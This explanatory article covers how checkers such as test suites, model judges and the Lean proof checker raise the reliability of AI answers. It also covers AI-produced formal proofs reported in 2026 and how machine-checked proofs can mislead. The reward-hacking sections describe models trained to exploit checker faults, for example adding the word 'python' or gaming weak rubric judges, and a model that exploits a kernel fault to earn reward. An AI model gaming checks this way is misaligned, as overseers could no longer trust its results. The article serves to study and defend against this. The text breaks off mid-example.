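# Checking AI answers with proof checkers, test suites and debate

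## How a checker makes an unreliable generator reliable

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text piece by piece and choose each piece partly at random. The same model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, so engineers often pair the model, called the generator, with a checker that examines each answer and accepts or rejects it. The checker can be a computer program, a set of software tests, another model or a person. The pair can be far more reliable than the generator alone, and a short formula gives the size of the gain.

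Even the best models need this help on long tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions of a kind most people can solve in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%. The test included only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so everyday error rates are probably lower, but small errors still compound over many steps. If a model is right 98% of the time at each step, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, it completes 100 steps without error about 13% of the time (0.98 to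 the hundredth power).

Engineers had the same problem with vacuum tubes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann proposed running identical copies of a machine and taking the majority's output. This controls errors only if each part fails less than a sixth of the time and independently of the others, and the result is never more reliable than the last part in the chain unless every signal runs on a large bundle of lines. Von Neumann estimated that a computer of 2,500 tubes would need 14,000-fold duplication to run eight hours between errors. Gacs and Reif (1988) state that, in general, replacing a circuit of *n* perfect parts takes on the order of *n* log *n* unreliable ones.

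Checking can take much less work than copying, because for many problems a right answer is easier to recognise than to find. A computer may take hours to find two numbers that multiply to a given large number, but anyone with a calculator can confirm them.

### The chance that an accepted answer is right

A checker can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). A checker is sound if it never, or very rarely, accepts a wrong answer.

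Let *p* be the share of the generator's answers that are right, *a* the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it rejects a right one. Of all the answers, a fraction *p*(1 − *b*) are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*a* are wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

*p*(1 − *b*) / ( *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* )

Suppose a checker rejects one right answer in ten (*b* = 0.1) and accepts one wrong answer in a hundred (*a* = 0.01). If the generator is right 20% of the time, 18% of its answers are right and accepted and 0.8% are wrong and accepted, so an accepted answer is right about 96% of the time. On a harder problem, where the generator is right 1% of the time, 0.9% of its answers are right and accepted and 0.99% are wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is then right only about 48% of the time, even though the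 checker's error rates are the same.

When the checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by (1 − *b*)/*a*, which is 90 for this checker. On the easy problem, odds of 1 to 4 become better than 22 to 1, but on the hard problem, odds of 1 to 99 become only 90 to 99. The checker would need a false acceptance rate about 25 times lower to give the same assurance on the hard problem as on the easy one.

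The checker accepts a given try with probability *s* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*, so the expected number of tries up to and including the first acceptance is 1/*s*.

| Generator's accuracy *p* | Expected tries (*a* = 0.01) | Accepted answer is right (*a* = 0.01) | Accepted answer is right (*a* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 5.3 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 18 | 83% | 98% |
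| 1% | 53 | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 8% | 47% |

*In every row b = 0.1.*

If a checker's chance *a* of accepting a wrong answer is 0.01, a generator that is never right still gets an answer accepted after about 100 tries on average. An answer accepted after many tries is therefore more likely to be wrong than one accepted early. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect and reports a test of it on mathematics problems. Human experts re-marked accepted answers, and the share that were wrong rose with the number of tries a problem had needed.

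False rejections usually do less harm than false acceptances, because they use up tries but leave the accepted answers no worse, or only slightly. They matter when tries are scarce. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that repairs reported faults in real software. With one attempt per fault, the agent fixed 32.5% of them. When a language model screened the attempts, the rate dropped to 25.1%, because the screen rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt.

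Real checkers differ widely in *a*, the share of wrong answers they accept. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports results for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A program that used fixed rules to compare the final answer with an answer key rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The language model's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 2.5. If a generator is right 20% of the time, more than 60% of the answers this checker accepts would be wrong.

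### Why more tries stop helping

The obvious way to use a checker is to sample answers from a small model until one passes. In 2024 some researchers hoped this would let small models match large ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that an imperfect checker limits the accuracy this method can reach. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that one will pass, but it doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be correct. Accuracy therefore can't exceed the probability that a passing answer is correct, however much computing is used.

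Iyengar later worked out the exact chance of ending up with a right answer to a single problem within *N* tries. It is *c*(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), where *c* is the ceiling from the acceptance formula. On the hard problem above, *c* is 0.48 and *s* is 0.019, so the chance is about 8% after 10 tries and 41% after 100, and it levels off at 48%. With a perfectly sound checker, success would be almost certain by the thousandth try.

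Stroebl and his co-workers tested their argument on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the few tests that come with each task as the checker, and a much larger set of tests to approximate whether a program was really correct. Some of the weaker models of the day could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. The team also weighed the harm of accepting a wrong program against the benefit of accepting a right one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, and when the harm was large enough, the best number was zero.

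Later tries are worse than earlier ones, even though the generator does not remember its failures, because the mix of problems changes. The easy ones drop out after a few tries, leaving those with a very small *p*, on which most acceptances are false. The mix also makes averages misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, succeeded in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 competition problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give at least one right answer on 96% of them. Iyengar calculated 61% from the model's record on each problem. This figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

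No checker can pick out a right answer that the generator never produces. For the strongest models, most of the remaining errors on simple questions are now of this kind. In the results of Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and at least one of four tries was right on 97.9% of questions, so even a flawless checker would have gained almost nothing by asking for more answers. The much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 68.7% to 83.6% on the same comparison. Even when more tries don't help, a flawless checker could still turn wrong answers into admitted failures, which is valuable for many uses.

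Running several checks helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because checkers tend to accept the same wrong answers. If two checks with *a* = 0.01 erred independently, a wrong answer would pass both only once in 10,000 times. But on MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A ninth judge would probably accept those answers too.

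The false acceptance rate also depends on the generator. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 model checkers and found that the checkers caught far fewer wrong answers when the generator was strong. Weak generators make surface errors, such as self-contradictions, which are easy to spot. Test suites show the same pattern. Iyengar found that HumanEval's own tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

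This is compatible with the 2024 result, in which the weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. That result concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while this one concerns the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests never reject a right program. By the formula, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The tests accept a larger share of the strong model's wrong programs, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more often right.

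### When the generator learns from the checker

The discussion so far treats *a* as a fixed number for a given generator and checker, but training changes it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a program checks each answer and returns the reward. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), this method has driven the recent progress of models that reason before they answer.

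Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one, and both become more common. Suppose 1% of a model's wrong answers pass, all because they contain a certain phrase. Each time such an answer is rewarded, the phrase becomes slightly more common. After enough training, nearly every wrong answer contains it, and *a*, the share of wrong answers that pass, has risen from 0.01 towards 1 even though the checker hasn't changed.

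Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that every false acceptance is a possible shortcut of this kind. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines hacking more strictly, as a rise in acceptance and a fall in correctness between two points in training. In its experiments, when exploiting answers made up half of the accepted answers at the start, correctness fell throughout the recorded period while acceptance rose, but when they made up a tenth, both rose.

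Not every error leads there. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a checker that errs at random and finds that learning depends on 1 − *a* − *b*. As long as this is positive, the errors mainly slow learning. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this, though some models tolerate errors much less well than others. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards.

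A checker's error is far more dangerous if the model can learn to trigger it. In another experiment from the same survey, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", even if the answer was wrong. After training, only 0.6% of the model's answers were right, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker. This only happens if the model can find the fault. One group trained a model for 800 steps on MBPP's tests, which accept some wrong programs, and false acceptances did not increase.

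*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often model judges gave wrong credit during training. The researchers trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, and a judge scored each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they checked the criteria for which the model had newly won credit, and counted a credit as wrong if three stronger judges all rejected it. With a weak judge, the wrong share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model was probably exploiting the weak judge rather than running out of easy criteria, because with a strong judge and the same questions the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. A judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate during training.

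### Three standards of correctness

The size of *a*, and how easily a model can increase it, depend most on the checker's standard of correctness.

A proof checker checks a proof against a formal statement, which is a claim about mathematics or about what a program does, written in a precise artificial language. It confirms that every step of the proof follows by fixed rules. Stroebl and his colleagues class proof checkers as free of false acceptances, and so exempt from the resampling ceiling. That holds only for the claim as written, because the checker cannot verify that the claim means what its author intended.

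A test suite replaces the general statement with examples of inputs and the outputs the program should give for them. A program that passes may still fail on other inputs. For example, one HumanEval task is to write a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a solution that wrongly turned decimal numbers into whole ones but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

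Many questions, such as whether a medical explanation is accurate or which of two readings of a long document is correct, have neither a formal statement nor a set of examples with known results. A judge must evaluate the answers instead, and the judge can be a person, a model or a vote among several models. These verdicts can be badly wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before the judge, in the hope that an opponent will expose errors the judge would have missed alone.

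## How proof checkers work and what they have certified

Mathematicians usually use a proof checker as part of a proof assistant, a program that also helps them write the proof. Most AI work on formal proofs now uses the proof assistant Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians later adopted it and built a shared library, Mathlib. By June 2026, more than 750 people had contributed over 270,000 theorems, according to the Lean developers.

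### From a statement to an accepted proof

Lean gives every expression a type. The number 5, for instance, has the type "natural number". A statement such as "2 + 2 = 4" is also a type, and its members are the proofs of that statement. To prove a statement, an author writes an expression, called a term, whose type is that statement.

Larger statements follow the same scheme. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that something holds for every number is a function that takes any number and returns a proof for that number.

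Here is a complete proof that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true.

```lean
theorem swap_and (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The statement comes before the `:=` sign and the proof after it. `Prop` means that A and B are statements, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if ... then". The proof is a function whose input, `h`, is a proof of "A and B". Lean checks it like this:

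1. `h` has type A ∧ B, because the statement makes that the function's input.
2. `h.right` is the second half of the pair, so it has type B. `h.left` is the first half and has type A.
3. `And.intro` joins two proofs into a pair and keeps their order. From `h.right` and `h.left` it makes a term of type B ∧ A.
4. The whole function therefore has type A ∧ B → B ∧ A. This matches the statement, and Lean accepts the theorem.

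Suppose the author forgets to swap the halves and writes `And.intro h.left h.right`. That would prove "A and B", but the theorem is "B and A". Lean rejects it and reports that `h.left` has type A where it expected type B.

Some comparisons need calculation. The term `rfl` proves an equation whose two sides evaluate to the same result. Lean accepts `rfl` as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because both sides evaluate to 4, and rejects it for 2 + 2 = 5 because the sides evaluate to 4 and 5.

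Terms for serious theorems are far too long to write by hand, so authors use tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. After each tactic, Lean displays the goals that remain. Four tactics prove the same small theorem:

| Tactic | What remains to prove |
|---|---|
| `intro h` | B ∧ A, given `h`, a proof of A ∧ B |
| `constructor` | B, and separately A |
| `exact h.right` | A |
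| `exact h.left` | nothing |

These commands produce the term above. A tactic can be a simple rule or a large search program with bugs in it. A bug may waste the author's time, but Lean still checks the term the tactic produces.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

Most of Lean's code helps people write proofs. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks them. It receives the statement and the finished proof term, works out the term's type and compares that type with the statement. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the term, so even a term that a model wrote at random is a proof if it passes. In the acceptance formula, the false acceptance rate *a* is zero by design, so an accepted proof is valid even if the generator almost never succeeds. However, a fault in the kernel could let an invalid proof through, and a valid proof may be of a formal statement that does not mean what its author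 intended.

Proof checkers were useful before AI could write proofs. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem because he still had doubts about his own proof. Johan Commelin led a team that confirmed the proof with minor corrections. According to the Lean developers, the team did this without fully understanding the proof.

A more extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. An internal AI model had written the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to have read in full, and there was no version in ordinary mathematical prose. Yet a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that they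 were fully confident the proof was correct.

People did have to read the statement, which was already in Mathlib and which experts had examined. It is about a line long: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and the two matched. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines, and several kernels by different programmers accepted the proof. The kernels read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

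An author could also cheat by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland (2026) listed the axioms behind the theorem in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and found only Lean's three standard ones. The exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes. One kernel, con-leche, checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80 threads. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is consistent. An older copy of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the exported proof because it did not support one kind of definition in the code.

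### Propose, read the error, repair

A language model can write Lean much as it writes other code. Software passes each proof the model writes to Lean, which either accepts it or returns an error message with the line that failed and the goals still open. The model then edits the proof and tries again. In the small theorem above, the message about `h.left` makes the fix almost obvious. On a hard theorem, the message may show only that a goal is still open, and the model must work out whether that goal is difficult or false.

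For long proofs, the model splits the theorem into lemmas, smaller statements that together imply it. Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing, so a model can write an outline with every lemma unproved, and Lean can check that the theorem follows from the lemmas. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) partly on proofs for which a large general model wrote the outlines and a smaller model proved the lemmas.

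Checking each lemma separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts a proof needs. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and the model proves each correctly half the time, independently of the others. If it writes the whole proof in one go, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 tries, which takes more than 10,000 lemma attempts. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the model keeps the ones that pass, it needs on average two attempts per lemma, or 20 in all. This only works with a very sound checker. If the checker accepted 1% of wrong lemma proofs, about one finished proof in ten would contain a wrong one.

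Choosing the lemmas is often the hard part. Many systems keep a tree of unfinished proofs, score each branch and concentrate the search on the most promising ones. Some also try to disprove lemmas, because a disproof shows that the outline needs to change. Extra attempts take computing time, but they do not make an accepted proof less trustworthy if the checker is sound.

### AlphaProof and training on the checker's verdict

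A proof checker's verdict can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2025).

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. The position is the list of open goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the position as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program uses both to decide which sequences of tactics to explore, much as DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero did with moves in chess and Go. If a tactic splits one goal into several, the player must prove all of them, so the search judges the position by the hardest one.

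The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than Mathlib contained, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, producing about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, Lean checked the results, and the network learned from the attempts that passed. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

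Many of the problems were translated into Lean incorrectly, but they were still usable exercises because each was a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. Only a valid proof earned the reward. Unless Lean itself had a fault, AlphaProof could therefore earn more reward only by proving or disproving more statements, and not by learning to include a particular word such as "python".

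However, a model gets no reward from a problem it never solves, and the hardest problems often go unsolved. When AlphaProof is given one of these, it trains again. A language model writes a very large number of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof practises on them to try to become able to prove the original.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry and failed on the other two, both in combinatorics. The three it solved included the contest's hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants had fully solved. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. But experts had translated the problems into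 Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

Two years later, AI systems are solving research problems. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, used an internal model stronger than its GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, about 10,000 copies worked at once for 88 hours and produced around 130 billion tokens, while Astra checked the answer. Cole (2026) reported in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that the formal verification then took another 17 hours. AlphaProof searches for its proofs inside Lean from the start, whereas here the Lean check came after the search. That check took hours, while Commelin's team had needed about a year and a half for Scholze's theorem.

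### What checked proofs had settled by December 2026

| Date of release (2026) | Result | Released by | What the Lean version covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | OpenAI | Fluid filling all of space, and fluid in a repeating box |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI | The proof found on 18 October |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | The blowup theorem, in three dimensions |
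| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | The hypothesis and its analogue for Dirichlet L-functions |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI | The theorem, with a separate formal proof from each company |
| 24 November | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false | OpenAI | The disproof |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | OpenAI | One counterexample |

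The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly must stay smooth, or whether the equations can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute's official description allows four answers, two of which are breakdowns and permit a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean code, covers both breakdowns for every positive viscosity. It also covers a blowup with no outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

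The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released related results in September but held one back because its Lean verification had not finished. Their November proof gives a stronger result than OpenAI's because it removes the outside force from Navier–Stokes. Tao (2026) outlined the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof starts from an approximate solution constructed by a computer, then shows rigorously that an exact solution lies nearby.

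Tao also ranked that day's three results by how well people understood them. The pair and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations. Their Navier–Stokes paper was readable in principle but still needed a proper rewrite, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean. All three had Lean versions, so passing Lean's check did not show how well anyone understood a proof.

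The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, puts a limit on how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's model found a proof on 18 October and had formalised it in Lean by the next day. The conjecture implies two other famous ones, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as raw research data and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

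VP ≠ VNP concerns how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum of many products, some with a plus sign and some with a minus. The permanent is the same sum with every sign plus. The determinant can be computed quickly, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot. Aaronson (2026) explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows an *n*-by-*n* permanent needs at least exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant *c*. Since *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), and *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds *k* log *n* for every *k*, no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Neither result covers number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there and the permanent equals the determinant.

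Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's Lean version of the claimed proof has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Anthropic released it before any mathematician had checked the proof. Aaronson thought the Lean proofs gave stronger assurance than journals normally require.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It held that you can get from any corner to any other along the edges by a route whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and sides. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalled running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. OpenAI's proof constructs polytopes on which the shortest route between some corners is longer than any fixed polynomial allows. Huiberts, in *The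 poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, wrote "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim" without having looked at the proof.

A Lean proof can cover less than the papers it accompanies. OpenAI's papers of 4 December claim that there are infinitely many spaces with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure from the standard one. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes that one exists. That is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the broader result rests on the papers alone. Such gaps are easy to see when there is a clear list of what Lean has checked. In August, OpenAI had released ten results with a file that named the Lean theorem behind each main claim. According to noze's *Ten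 mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, anyone checking the translation into Lean had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

### Questions with no formal statement

The Hirsch result also shows that Lean can confirm what follows for an idealised method, but not how closely that method resembles real software. The result rules out a polynomial guarantee for the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, provided the method moves only from corner to corner along the edges. Real simplex software shifts the problem's constraints slightly and uses rounded numbers, and Huiberts sees little practical relevance in the result. The smallest polytope in the construction has around 10^(10^19) dimensions.

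Someone could write a formal model of the software and prove theorems about the model instead of the software itself. But a persuasive legal argument, for example, has no agreed definition in Lean, so the kernel has no type to check a term against.

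## How a machine-checked proof can still mislead

When Lean accepts a proof, readers usually conclude that the theorem is true, but they can be wrong for three reasons. A fault in the kernel can make it accept an invalid proof. The software around the kernel can display a proof as complete when it depends on something the kernel never checked. The formal statement can mean something different from the theorem its author intended. All three happened in 2026. Wrong statements are far more common than kernel faults, although kernel faults made the news.

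### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI help, that the conjecture is false. Lean accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, but the proof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes, skybrian quotes at length from Leonardo de Moura's account of what went wrong.

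The fault concerned inductive types, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, members contain collections of other members, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary type to handle such definitions, and in one unusual situation part of the original definition was lost before the kernel had checked it. That part could contain an expression of the wrong type, which could lead the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, a statement that should be unprovable. Any statement follows from `False`, so one more step gives a proof or a disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

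Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression, but Kumar's proof bypassed the front end with a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean while Lean processes a file. The metaprogram sent the definition directly to the kernel. Nanoda did make the check that the official kernel skipped, but an older version accepted the hidden expression because of an unrelated gap.

| Date (2026) | Event |
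|---|---|
| About 21 July | Jeremy Chen's report leads to a fix for the gap in nanoda |
| 22 July | Lean 4.32.1 fixes a different kernel fault |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the disproof |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of `False` and reports it; the Lean developers push a fix an hour later and release Lean 4.32.2 |
| 10 August | Lean 4.33.0 adds further kernel fixes |

Kumar believed the proof matched a newly reported gap in nanoda by coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such faults. The fault of 22 July fits Breitner's explanation, since Patrick Hulin discovered it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

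In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with expert help, found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. The July faults came to light only four months later, so the search probably found nothing in Lean as much because of its own limits as because of the kernel's quality. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) then listed three more soundness faults and a possible fourth. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, pointed out in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have also found soundness faults in Isabelle and many other systems.

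A kernel fault is rarer than a gap in a test suite but much more serious. A test suite with a gap accepts certain wrong programs, but a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` will accept any statement. If a generator can exploit the fault, the false acceptance rate *a* rises from 0 to 1. A model that found such a fault by chance during training could earn the reward on every problem, including those whose statements are false.

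### Check marks that promise too much

The editor's display can also mislead even when the kernel is correct. The editor most Lean users work with shows two blue check marks beside a theorem that has passed. The Lean Language Reference warns that they appear even if the theorem uses a lemma whose proof is only the placeholder `sorry`. Lean treats a `sorry` as an axiom, so a command that lists the theorem's axioms reveals that a proof is missing.

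Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a tiny "proof" of the same theorem with the blue marks that indicate Lean accepted it. The "proof" exploited a function that extracts part of a text. In one extreme case, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code gave a non-empty one. The "proof" used both results to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's theorem.

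The kernel was not at fault. An author who wants Lean to trust the result of compiled code has to use a special tactic, which adds an axiom. The list of axioms therefore showed a fourth entry after Lean's three standard ones. The Lean developers fixed the worst part of the problem about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

An author may add an axiom for an honest reason, such as assuming a well-known earlier result that would take too long to formalise. But Rute (2025) argued in a discussion among Lean users that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

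Readers also can't be sure from the source code which theorem Lean has checked. Lean lets users define their own notation and even replace the command that declares a theorem. Mathematicians find this convenient, but it means a file can appear to state one theorem while the kernel checks a different one.

### Comparator and second kernels

The Lean Language Reference places AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as malicious code. For anything in that category it recommends a tool called Comparator, which works roughly as follows:

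1. A reviewer writes a trusted file that contains the statement of the theorem without a proof.
2. Comparator compiles the untrusted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage its code can do.
3. It exports the resulting statements, definitions and proof terms as plain data, which cannot run any code.
4. It checks that the exported theorem matches the trusted statement and uses only permitted axioms, and passes the proof to a kernel.

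This protects against false check marks, altered notation and metaprograms that tamper with Lean while it runs, but not against a kernel fault that survives the export. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the fault behind the Collatz disproof was of this kind. So was one of the faults the developers fixed in August. Most of the others, including the one Hulin found, could not get past Comparator.

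Running the exported proof through a second kernel, written by someone else, can catch such faults. The Lean developers run a public arena to which anyone can submit a kernel, because a disagreement between two kernels reveals a fault in at least one of them. Different programmers seldom make the same mistake, so a second kernel protects very well against accidental faults, but less well against someone who searches for a proof that both kernels accept. The Collatz proof relied on two unrelated faults at once, though this worked only with a version of nanoda that was already out of date.

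Some kernels are also less independent than they look. The lean4lean kernel had the same fault as the official one because its code for handling inductive types is translated from the official code.

Verifying a result again in a different proof assistant makes the check more independent. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. Lean proofs appeared the same day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a separate verification in Isabelle. This was practical because the counterexample is an explicit formula and verifying it is mostly calculation. Redoing the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in another system would be much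 harder.

Programmers can also prove a kernel correct. The con-leche kernel, which checked the Riemann proof, already has such a proof. Mario Carneiro and others are working on one for lean4lean, and nested inductive types are among the last parts left. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a verified checker for a different logic, and published the Collatz disproof around the launch of a company that uses Candle. A verified kernel still runs on ordinary hardware, and its correctness proof covers only the rules of logic that its authors wrote down.

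### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of real numbers has a largest value there. Mathematicians call such a set compact. Someone might translate the theorem into Lean like this:

```lean
theorem extreme_value (s : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hs : IsCompact s) (hf : ContinuousOn f s) :
    ∃ x ∈ s, ∀ y ∈ s, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
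```

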